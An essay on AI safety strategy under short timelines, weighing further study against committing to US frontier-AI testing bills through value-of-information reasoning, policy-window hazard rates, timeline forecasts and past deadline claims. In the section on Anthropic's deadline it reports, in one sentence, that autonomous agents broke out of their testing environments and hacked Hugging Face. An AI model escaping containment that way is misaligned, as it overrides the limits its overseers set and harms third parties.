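# When to stop investigating and commit in AI safety strategy under short timelines

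## The choice between investigating further and acting

AI safety strategy is the planning of efforts to keep advanced AI from causing large-scale harm. It includes deciding which laws to support, which research to fund, and which companies to work with or oppose. Planners often cannot tell whether a proposed step would help or hurt. More study may settle the matter, but if very powerful AI arrives within a few years, the chance to act may pass before they have an answer. They therefore have to choose between investigating further and committing, which means putting resources or reputation behind one course in a way that is hard to undo.

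Suppose a small policy group in Washington must decide in December 2026 whether to endorse a law that would require testing of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals in the US Congress. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models, and each would give the government power to block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in who does the testing and how strict the standards are. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organizations.

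The argument for endorsing a federal law that requires testing is that a test may catch a dangerous model before it does damage. One argument against is that the tests may not be ready. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework and concluded that its most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. A federal law may also displace better state laws. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), two members of the House released a draft in June 2026 that would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the affected state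 rules covered the training, evaluation and release of frontier models. Finally, a poor law may stay in place. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), scholars who want regulation to adjust to evidence warn that rules tend to persist even when new evidence suggests a change.

So the group does not know whether the law would reduce risk or entrench a bad regime. This uncertainty about whether an action does more good than harm is called sign uncertainty. It is worse than uncertainty about the size of a benefit, because a group that knows a law would help can endorse it and lose little, while a group unsure of the sign may be using its reputation to make things worse. The same doubt applies to AI safety work more broadly. The online post *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* notes a worry that safety work, including the design of model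 evaluations, speeds up AI progress. Its writer, who is sympathetic to the field, guesses that the chance AI safety has been net positive so far is "maybe 60%", but admits to having no properly considered view.

### What more study can turn up

The best reason to keep studying is that the next finding may reverse the plan. Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk in Oxford, called such a finding a crucial consideration, meaning an argument or fact that would reverse a plan if the planner took it into account. His example is a hiker who keeps refining a route by compass, works out how much water to pour away to travel lighter, and then notices that the compass magnet has come loose. The needle bore no relation to north, so all the refinement was worthless.

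Crucial considerations can also arrive in series, each pointing the opposite way from the one before. Bostrom's term for this is a deliberation ladder, and the main example is public funding for nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale:

- Fund it, because it promises better medicine, manufacturing and clean energy.
- Do not fund it, because terrorists or armies could build new weapons with it.
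- Fund it, because someone will develop it anyway, and responsible people should get there first.
- Do not fund it, because the responsible people are already ahead, and more money only shortens the time to prepare.
- Fund it at once, because serious preparation starts only when a large project does, and a project that starts early runs longer.
- Oppose funding, because superintelligence may arrive first and remove the danger.
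- Do not oppose it, because opposition would alienate the scientists whose cooperation matters.

The advice reverses six times, and every step is reasonable. The policy group could go through a similar series of reversals. It might back the law because testing catches dangerous models, then hold off because the methods are immature and a pass would give false comfort. It might then return to backing the law because a regulator with a mandate and a budget would get the methods built. But rules persist, and an immature test might stay in force for years. A law could instead leave the methods to an agency that updates them. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes an October framework in which Cantwell proposed this.

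Bostrom saw no reason to think that a series of considerations, each reversing the previous conclusion, stops where the thinker happens to stop. Nobody has a list of all the considerations that bear on an AI law, so nobody can know when they have finished studying it. Feedback would help. Bostrom suggests that ordinary personal decisions produce fewer reversals partly because billions of people have already tried things out and seen the results. But nobody has yet seen how an AI testing law works when the kind of AI it is meant for arrives.

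This problem is less serious if each new argument moves the estimate less than the previous one did. The group's view will then settle, and a few more weeks of study will make little difference. It will not settle if the sixth argument moves the estimate as much as the first. Bostrom chose unstable examples to illustrate the problem, but in the same talk he judged that some goals, such as international peace and progress on controlling AI, look good fairly reliably. He also advised shifting one's estimate by less than a striking new argument seems to warrant, since another may follow.

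### What waiting costs

When the opportunity to act has an end date, further study uses up the time left to act. The most important deadline here is the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A person's timelines are their probability distribution over when this happens, and "short" timelines put the arrival within a few years. In *Radical Optionality*, an April 2026 essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock assume only a real possibility that transformative AI arrives within the next ten years or so. That is enough to create a dilemma for governments, which may lock in badly designed rules if they act too early and lose the chance to act if they wait too long.

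A window is the period during which an action can still have its effect. Windows often close before transformative AI arrives, for ordinary reasons. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in mid-September that the window for Congress to act before the November midterm elections was essentially shut. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. By early December the three proposals had been put forward. This was too late for a group that wanted a law before the midterms, but a group that wanted a good law at some point now had stronger texts to choose from. Waiting had also removed one of the main objections, since none of the three overrode stronger state laws.

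Closing dates are usually uncertain, so it helps to describe them by a hazard rate, the chance that a window closes in the next period given that it is still open. If the hazard rate is a constant *h* per month, the chance that the window is still open after *n* months is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. At 10% a month, that chance is 53% after six months and 28% after a year.

An action also has a lead time, the time between starting it and its taking effect, and the SAFE AI Act's is long. The Commerce Secretary would gain emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of the measures would start only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill this month, most of it would not take effect until the middle of 2028. That leaves someone with short timelines very little room for another year of study.

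Other people act while a group investigates. The White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, and the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current approval process into law. If a group waits, others may set the definitions without it, but it may also learn from watching how the audits go.

### When information is worth having

Even a study that takes no time or money is useful only if its findings could change the choice. If the group would endorse the law whatever the study found, the study cannot improve the outcome.

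Suppose endorsing the law is worth +1 if the law helps and −1 if it harms, and staying out is worth 0. The group thinks the law is 60% likely to help, so endorsing now has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Now suppose a study would give the right verdict 80% of the time, whether the law helps or harms. If the group waited for the study and endorsed only after a favorable verdict, the expected value would be 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is 0.2 higher than endorsing now.

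A study that is right only 55% of the time adds nothing, because an unfavorable verdict would lower the group's confidence only from 60% to about 55%, which still favors endorsing. In this setup, a study has to be right more than 60% of the time to change the group's decision. A study that revealed the truth with certainty would raise the expected value to 0.6, a gain of 0.4, which is the most that any research could add.

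Delay reduces the gain. If there were an even chance that the window would close before the 80% study finished, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the same as endorsing today.

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald built a theory of machine reasoning on the same principle in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. A program with limited time must choose which calculations to run as well as which action to take. They treated each calculation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the final choice minus the loss from the delay. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of the relevant chapter, describes a calculation as pointless if it cannot make a difference or if the loss from the delay outweighs the gain. A program that follows the theory acts when no remaining calculation is worth the delay.

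### Deciding how long to decide

Someone has to estimate the value of the next study, and deciding how much thought to put into that estimate takes further thought. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, calls this the regress problem, in which a theory of rational choice that accounts for the limits of the chooser's mind generates decision problems of higher and higher order. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) points out that choosing calculations optimally is itself intractable, even for computers, and develops a method that learns to approximate the optimal choice.

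Thorstad reviews two common philosophical replies. One weakens the standard, so that a rational agent need not find the best choice. The other judges an act by the quality of the deliberation that led to it. This second reply has the odd result that sensible deliberation will sometimes lead to an act that looks irrational when judged by itself.

In practice, people usually decide when to stop by fixing a simple rule beforehand and following it. The economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), gives the example of a person selling a house. Each day the seller sets an acceptance price and takes the best offer above it. The optimal price equals what the seller can expect to get by keeping the house today and pricing optimally from tomorrow on, but finding it requires virtually complete information about the offers that will come on every later day. A real seller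 starts high, watches the offers, and adjusts the price until one is acceptable, without calculating any probabilities. Simon called this satisficing, which means setting an aspiration level and taking the first option that meets it. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he explained that satisficing spares the searcher from estimating the costs and returns of further search in a situation that is already too complex to work out.

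An acceptance price is an example of a stopping rule, which is set in advance and determines when to stop investigating and choose. A stopping rule does not entirely remove the regress, because someone must still pick the rule, but they pick it once, and it only needs to be roughly right.

The policy group cannot directly copy the house seller's rule. The seller knows what each offer is worth and learns from a run of offers, while the group cannot observe a law's value and may get only one or two chances at a testing law. A law may also look satisfactory only because the group has missed a crucial consideration. So the group has to base its rule on its own confidence. It might endorse the law once it is 75% sure that the law helps, decline if its confidence falls below 40%, and on March 1 act on whatever it then believes. Setting the 75% threshold requires a separate calculation.

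### What the strategist must estimate

That calculation needs four estimates. The first is the group's current confidence that the law does more good than harm. The group should write this figure down before it starts the next round of study, so that it can tell afterward whether the study changed its confidence.

A group deciding whether to keep investigating also needs to know how fast it is learning. The best guide available is its own record of how far its confidence moved over the last few months of work, which it can use to judge whether another few months could plausibly change its choice. A group whose confidence has gone from 58% to 61% since the summer is learning slowly, though a single new argument may still reverse its view.

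Then there is how soon the window may close, which takes in both the hazard rate and the lead time.

Last, the group must judge how reversible the action is. Bostrom's first advice to people who suspect there are crucial considerations they haven't discovered was not to act hastily, particularly in ways they cannot take back. The group can withdraw an endorsement with some damage to its reputation, and it risks almost nothing by commenting on a draft bill. Congress would find it much harder to repeal a statute. The group should therefore want more confidence before it uses its influence to get a law passed than before it suggests changes to a draft.

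## Working out when a chance to act will end

A planner deciding whether to keep investigating needs to know the last date on which a particular action can start and still take effect before its window closes. To find this last useful start date, the planner estimates when the window will close and subtracts the action's lead time. If the window closes in December 2029 and the action takes two years, the last useful start date is December 2027, even if transformative AI does not arrive until 2035.

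Advanced AI will end some chances to act, but people mean different things by its arrival. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) separates several events that people run together when they discuss timelines, including the development of a system with particular abilities, the moment when AI runs AI research with people effectively out of the loop, and the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) uses the point at which AI dramatically changes the world, because plans that produce results after that point will probably be heavily disrupted. When a reader complained that this was too vague to measure, Ord replied in the forum discussion that the forecast is meant to find the date by which people must have had their effect. A precise milestone, such as AI replacing 99% of remote jobs, would need a second forecast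 to connect it to that date.

### Lead times for four kinds of work

A change to how an AI company tests or monitors its own models can have a short lead time, because a few managers can order it. The chance to make the change may also end early. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, notes that many AI safety researchers now work at or with the leading companies. It expects their influence to shrink if governments take control of AI projects or if the leading AI work moves to China. Someone with a good idea for a company's safety procedures could lose the chance to use it years before transformative AI arrives.

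A national law's phase-in period begins only after the legislature passes it. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI gave March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher, a system that could advance AI research under human supervision. The SAFE AI Act has an 18-month phase-in, so Congress would have had to pass it by September 2026 for most of its measures to be in force by March 2028. Its emergency powers could still take effect in time.

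Treaties take longer because their steps come in sequence. Governments have to agree to talk, settle terms, ratify them and find ways to check that the others comply. Some of these steps depend on ideas that nobody has had yet. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their nuclear-capable bombers, and that someone eventually thought of sawing them in half in view of the other side's spy planes.

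How long it takes to train new researchers depends on their background. An engineer who already knows machine learning may do useful safety research within a year, while a student starting a doctorate will need several.

The table uses the same closing date, December 2029, for all of these. The lead times are rough assumptions, chosen to show how far apart the start dates are.

| Action | Assumed lead time | Last useful start date |
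|---|---|---|
| Change a company's testing procedure | 3 months | September 2029 |
| Retrain an experienced engineer | 1 year | December 2028 |
| Pass a national law and phase it in | 2 years | December 2027 |
| Negotiate a treaty with inspections | 4 years | December 2025 |
| Take a student through a doctorate | 5 years | December 2024 |

A planner who was certain of the closing date would not start the treaty or the doctorate, and would have a year left to study the law. But hardly anyone can be certain of the date, and that changes how much they lose by delaying.

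### A fixed closing date and an uncertain one

Suppose first that a window will definitely close in three years and the action takes two. A group can study for a year before starting and still finish just in time. If it waits any longer, it will finish too late and the work will be worthless. Some real windows close on a known date. For example, bills that Congress has not passed expire when its two-year term ends in January. Even then, the group should keep a margin, because after a full year's delay a project that overruns by a month will miss the window.

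Now suppose that nobody knows the closing date and that the window has a constant hazard rate of 20% a year, so an open window has an 80% chance of staying open for another year. The action takes two years and succeeds only if the window stays open until it is finished. If work starts today, the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. If work starts in a year, the window has to stay open for three years, and the chance is 51%. In general, after a delay of *d* years, the chance is 0.8 raised to the power *d* + 2.

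| Delay before starting | Chance of finishing, fixed date | Chance of finishing, 20% yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 64% |
| 1 year | 100% | 51% |
| 2 years | 0% | 41% |
| 3 years | 0% | 33% |

Under the constant hazard, each year of delay removes a fifth of whatever chance is left, but starting is still worthwhile in any year. A three-month study reduces the remaining chance by about 5%, a loss that a good study can easily make up for.

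A longer lead time also means the action must start earlier if the chance to act ends on a fixed date. Under a constant hazard, a longer lead time lowers the action's value, but a year's delay still reduces that value by the same proportion. For example, an action that takes four years has a 41% chance of finishing in time if it starts today and a 33% chance if it starts next year, which is again a loss of a fifth.

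Both groups might say "we have about three years," because at a 20% yearly hazard the window has about an even chance of closing within three years. The difference matters because the first group can spend a year on research without risking its chance to act, while the second would run a 20% risk of losing it.

Forecasts of AI's arrival look more like the second case. Ord takes the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and splits it by US presidential term. As of March 2026 it gave a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current term, 35% during the next and 13% during the one after, with 24% spread over later terms. This implies that if transformative AI has not already arrived, the chance of it arriving is roughly 11% a year for the rest of this term, 15% a year in the next and 10% a year in the third. Even a forecaster known for short timelines was predicting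 a fairly steady yearly chance, with no date after which it is too late to start. He has since shortened his timeline considerably.

### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) then revised the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, in November. All of the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. The term means roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate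 all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Three months earlier, in August, the same group had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that their timelines had become only slightly shorter and that they felt somewhat more confident. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of the speedup they now infer from METR's report. A planner who worked out a start date from the August forecast would have had to redo it in November, so it makes sense to record the forecast behind a start date along with the date.

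Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, changed his mind in the same month. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is how quickly AI came to solve hard mathematical problems, since much AI research also consists of well-defined problems with checkable answers.

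Other informed people put the date much later. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed the chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, produces systems better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%, and Erdil at around 20%. Erdil doubts that AI systems with a fixed stock of computer chips could speed up their own improvement for long enough, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Mowshowitz is between them, at somewhat under 50% for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

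Surveys give later dates still. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in April and May 2026 when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The definition is demanding because the system has to outperform a strong professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

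Recent experience is a reason not to rely on the late dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off. Company leaders expected slightly faster progress than occurred, and what they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18. If the same ratio applied to the 18 months that OpenAI gave itself in September, its automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031. However, Todd's comparison mostly concerns test scores, mathematics and revenue. Most forecasters rightly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now, and when a window closes may depend on changes like those.

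The policy group can use these figures without deciding who is right. Suppose Congress passed the SAFE AI Act at the end of June 2027, so that its main measures took effect at the end of 2028, and suppose they would be useless after an intelligence explosion. The measures have a less than even chance of arriving in time on Kokotajlo's forecast, and about an 80% chance on Erdil's. The disagreement therefore changes the law's expected value by roughly a factor of two, but it cannot turn a helpful law into a harmful one, which is the group's other worry.

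### Planning across the whole distribution

Ord argues that a planner should not pick a side, because well-informed people disagree so widely that a narrow forecast amounts to assuming that most of them are wrong. Many of them are also unsure. In the spring, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away.

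He warns policymakers not to treat the uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date suits them, and not to wait for it to clear. He thinks it is very unlikely to clear before the events happen, and by then only hurried, blunt responses will be possible.

Ord uses writing a book as an example of planning across the range. He estimates that a book takes about five years to plan, sell, write, publish and have an effect, and in March he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. A new book would therefore have about 80% of the value it would have if transformative AI were certain to come later. He once thought it was too late to write another book, but now thinks he gave the argument for that too much weight.

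The calculation applies to any slow project. If a project has a chance *S* of finishing in time, it is better than a quick alternative when its results would be more than 1/*S* times as valuable. With Ord's 80% chance of finishing in time, the threshold is 1.25 times. One commenter in the forum discussion gave a 50% chance of fully automated AI research within five years, which raises the threshold to twice as valuable. If the chance of automation were 75%, the threshold would be four times. Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best, so some slow projects are still the better choice under the harsher forecasts. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time.

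He also names a factor that favors quick work. Direct work may have extra value now because fewer people work on AI safety and governance than will later. In some cases, this matters more than the chance that a slow project finishes too late.

A broad forecast also affects which plans are worth making. Ord points out that if transformative AI comes in 2035, there may be different leading companies, a different government and a much stronger Chinese chip industry. Plans built around today's officeholders and firms would then lose value, and plans that are politically impossible now may become possible. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback if it takes longer.

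### Whether long-timeline work can wait

Many strategists who think AI could arrive over a wide range of dates still concentrate on the early scenarios. They usually argue that people should do the work that suits an early arrival first, because it must happen now or not at all, whereas little is lost by putting off the work that suits a late arrival if AI does come late. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave an early version of this argument. All else being equal, he preferred earlier work and risks that might come early, because extra work has diminishing returns and more people will work on the risks in the future. He argued that even if AI is fairly unlikely to arrive early, that scenario may deserve more investment than it gets, because nobody will have time to address it later.

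Other considerations support the same conclusion. Planners can foresee the near future better, so they can aim their work more accurately. Switching from short-timeline to long-timeline plans is also easier than the reverse. The commenter who gave the 50% figure expects work aimed at short timelines to remain fairly useful if AI comes late, and thinks work aimed at long timelines would be less useful if AI comes early.

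But some work has to happen in sequence, and extra money or staff at the end will not speed it up. Five students cannot complete one doctorate in a fifth of the time. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, took 17 years to grow past 10,000 members after Ord helped found it in 2009. Forethought's examples include building up AI safety research in China and supporting candidates for state or junior national offices, who may need a decade to reach influential ones. It concludes that putting off long-timeline work sometimes has drawbacks.

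Working out a project's last useful start date settles part of this dispute. Suppose transformative AI arrives in 2038, Ord's median, and a program to build a new research field needs ten years. Although this is long-timeline work, it has to start by 2028, about a year from now, and a group that waits until the short-timeline danger has passed will miss that deadline. The advice to do such work later holds for projects that more people or money could speed up, such as drafting a set of model rules, but not for projects with many steps that must be done in order.

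People also differ about which futures they can still improve. If someone thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the danger probably comes from advanced AI arriving unusually early, which is a reason to plan for that case. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may conclude that success is realistic only if advanced AI arrives late, and plan for that. Personal circumstances matter too. A junior civil servant will have more influence in ten years, while a senior engineer at an AI company may have the most influence now.

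### Forethought's estimates of leverage

Forethought tried to quantify part of this question by comparing three scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, which it calls short, medium and long timelines. It defines leverage as how much good a given effort does if a scenario comes true, regardless of how likely the scenario is. For work that prevents AI from taking over, leverage is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of the future if no takeover happens. Earlier discussions had concentrated on the reduction in risk, and Forethought estimated the value of the future without a takeover.

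Two Forethought researchers each guessed four probabilities for every scenario: that the world avoids an extreme concentration of power, that it avoids other catastrophes such as war or engineered pandemics, that people with good enough values hold influence, and that those people do not later go wrong in working out or combining their values. Multiplying the four gives the value of the future as a share of the best possible one. The first researcher's figures were 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50, or 0.21, for 2027, and 0.27 for 2035. The second's were much lower, at 0.044 and 0.068. Dividing the 2035 value by the 2027 value gives about 1.3 for the first researcher and 1.5 for the second, so Forethought found that the future is worth 30% to 50% more on medium timelines than on short ones. Short timelines lose value mainly because a few people are more likely to seize power, while long ones lose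 it mainly because authoritarian governments, particularly China's, are likely to have more influence.

Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would meet that threshold, and advises them to focus on shorter timelines. For funders it leans toward dates nearer 2035, because projects need time to grow and researchers need time to train, so nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year. A slower transition might also let funders hire large numbers of AI researchers. For work that aims to make the future better if humanity avoids a takeover, Forethought tentatively recommends planning for 2045.

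Forethought calls the document a rough research note and says its simplifying assumptions are too strong. The researchers describe several of their inputs as "illegible guesses" and say that estimates made on a different day could easily have put short timelines ahead. They think the main lesson is the conceptual point that people should count the value of the future as well as the reduction in risk.

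The 30% to 50% advantage is also small enough for a planner's own forecast to outweigh it. Suppose a planner gives the 2027 scenario a 40% chance and the 2035 scenario a 20% chance, and could reduce the risk equally in both. On the first researcher's figures, the weight is 0.4 × 0.21 = 0.084 for 2027 and 0.2 × 0.27 = 0.054 for 2035. If the probabilities are swapped, the weights become 0.042 for 2027 and 0.108 for 2035.

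## Judging claims that a window is closing

A last useful start date is only as reliable as the estimate of when the window closes. Planners usually get that estimate from someone else, often someone who wants them to act. People have warned for years that the time to govern AI is running out, and what happened after the earlier warnings gives some idea of how much weight the next one deserves.

### Why windows open and close

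The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of policy windows in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on US health and transportation policy. He wanted to know why an idea can sit unused for years and then suddenly become law. He concluded that a policy window opens when officials recognize a problem, specialists have a workable proposal ready, and the political climate favors action, all at the same time. Advocates then have a short time to attach their proposal to the problem.

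Windows close for ordinary reasons. Officials may feel they have dealt with the problem, even if they passed only a weak law. The accident that drew attention may fade from the news, or a sympathetic committee chair may leave office. Sometimes nobody has a proposal ready. Most of these conditions can change, since there will be other accidents and elections. So on Kingdon's account, a missed window often means a delay, though he also stressed that windows open infrequently.

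AI may close a policy window permanently, which did not happen in Kingdon's cases. If AI systems become too capable for any institution to control, no election will reopen the chance to regulate them. Many claims about AI policy mix temporary and permanent closings, and a planner deciding how long to study needs to know which one a speaker means.

### Two claims from before 2020

In June 1945 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, chaired by the physicist James Franck, urged the US government not to use the atomic bomb on Japan without warning. They argued that a surprise attack would damage the chance of an international agreement to control nuclear weapons, and estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The United States proposed international control in 1946, and the Soviet Union refused. The Soviet Union tested a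 bomb in August 1949, just over four years after the committee's warning. The scientists were right about what would close the window and roughly when, but governments later agreed to narrower limits, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

In the second case, which concerns AI itself, the window may really have closed. In July 2015 AI researchers signed an open letter, organized by the Future of Life Institute, that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They expected such weapons to be feasible within years and feared an arms race once any major power built them. In 2017 more than 100 founders of robotics and AI companies told the United Nations that there was not long to act. UN talks followed, but ten years after the first letter governments had not agreed on a ban, and both sides in the war in Ukraine were using drones with some ability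 to steer themselves to a target.

### The push that followed ChatGPT

The Future of Life Institute published another open letter in March 2023. Its signatories, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. The signatories named no date after which a pause would come too late, so we can check only whether the request was met. No leading lab announced a pause, and in May Google said it was training its Gemini model.

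The idea did come back after three and a half years. According to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), in September 2026 Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown in AI development. Two of the three run companies that the 2023 signatories had asked to stop.

Advocates also wanted binding law. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, describes how groups worried about frontier AI saw the public attention after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 as an opening and worked hard to use it. Their main attempt in the United States was California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and required their developers to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down, and, from January 2026, hire outside auditors every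 year. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, partly because it singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used.

Newsom also asked a group of researchers to advise on an alternative. Wiener drew on their work for a new, weaker bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly one year after the veto, so California's window had reopened within a year. The law took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers, but it does not require audits.

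### Anthropic's eighteen months

A claim that a window is closing is easier to check if it includes a date. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, published at the end of October 2024, urged governments to act within eighteen months because the chance to prevent risks in advance was "closing fast." The eighteen months ran out at the end of April 2026.

Anthropic wanted companies to publish their safety policies and risk evaluations, with some way for outsiders to verify them. It also wanted incentives that would make those policies effective, and rules simple enough to avoid needless burdens. It preferred a federal law but doubted that Congress would act fast enough, so it proposed state laws as a backstop. It warned that delay might lead to hasty rules that hampered progress and still failed to prevent harm.

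The backstop arrived in time. Newsom signed SB 53 in the eleventh month, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in the fourteenth, although that law doesn't take effect until January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

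Congress passed no frontier safety law in those eighteen months, and parts of the federal government tried to block state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a provision that would have blocked their enforcement for ten years. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Then, in the last month of Anthropic's period, the politics changed. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, and Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a "remarkable shift" in the debate that followed, most visible among administration officials who had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI. Within a few weeks that spring, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill, the White House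 issued an executive order on AI security, and two House members released the draft Great American AI Act. The governor of Illinois signed the state's bill, SB 315, in July, almost three months after Anthropic's date. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Those audits start in 2028, two years later than SB 1047's would have.

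Anthropic's forecast of the danger has been more accurate than its deadline. In the 2024 post, it recalled warning a year earlier that frontier models might pose real cyber and biological risks within two to three years, or roughly late 2025 to late 2026. Bullock calls Mythos's cyber capabilities unprecedented. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that in July autonomous agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. So the chance to regulate before the cyber risk appeared ended at about the time Anthropic expected, but the chance to pass laws improved, largely because the risk had appeared.

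Its warning about hasty rules has not come true so far. The Illinois law is stronger than the two that preceded it, and the three federal proposals the policy group is weighing this month are stronger than the June draft. But the proper test would be an AI disaster that frightens legislators into passing rules in a rush, and that has not happened yet.

### The red lines deadline

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, more than 300 prominent figures backed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, organized by the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and others. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 to ban certain AI uses and behaviors worldwide, such as giving an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons, with robust enforcement. The signatories wanted governments to act before the window for "meaningful intervention" closed. The end of 2026 was their target for the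 agreement, and they did not argue that the window would close then.

With less than four weeks left, governments have not reached such an agreement and show little sign of doing so. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, was still calling for international red lines on September 7 (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Two weeks later, the leaders of more than twenty countries appealed for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that France did not sign.

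The obstacle to an agreement is now politics rather than a failure to recognize the problem. The Center on International Cooperation counts 128 of 194 speeches at this year's General Assembly as raising AI, up from five delegations four years earlier. The Security Council also held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. But the White House science adviser told the Council that dialogue must not drift toward global governance, and Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quotes Trump rejecting any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The United States and China did make a narrow deal on AI incidents.

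Two weaker substitutes appeared in November. One was the Paris Call, which President Emmanuel Macron hosted on November 9 and which six countries and ten AI companies signed. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the text contains no shared risk limits. CeSIA, which had helped organize the red lines campaign, said the declaration lacked teeth.

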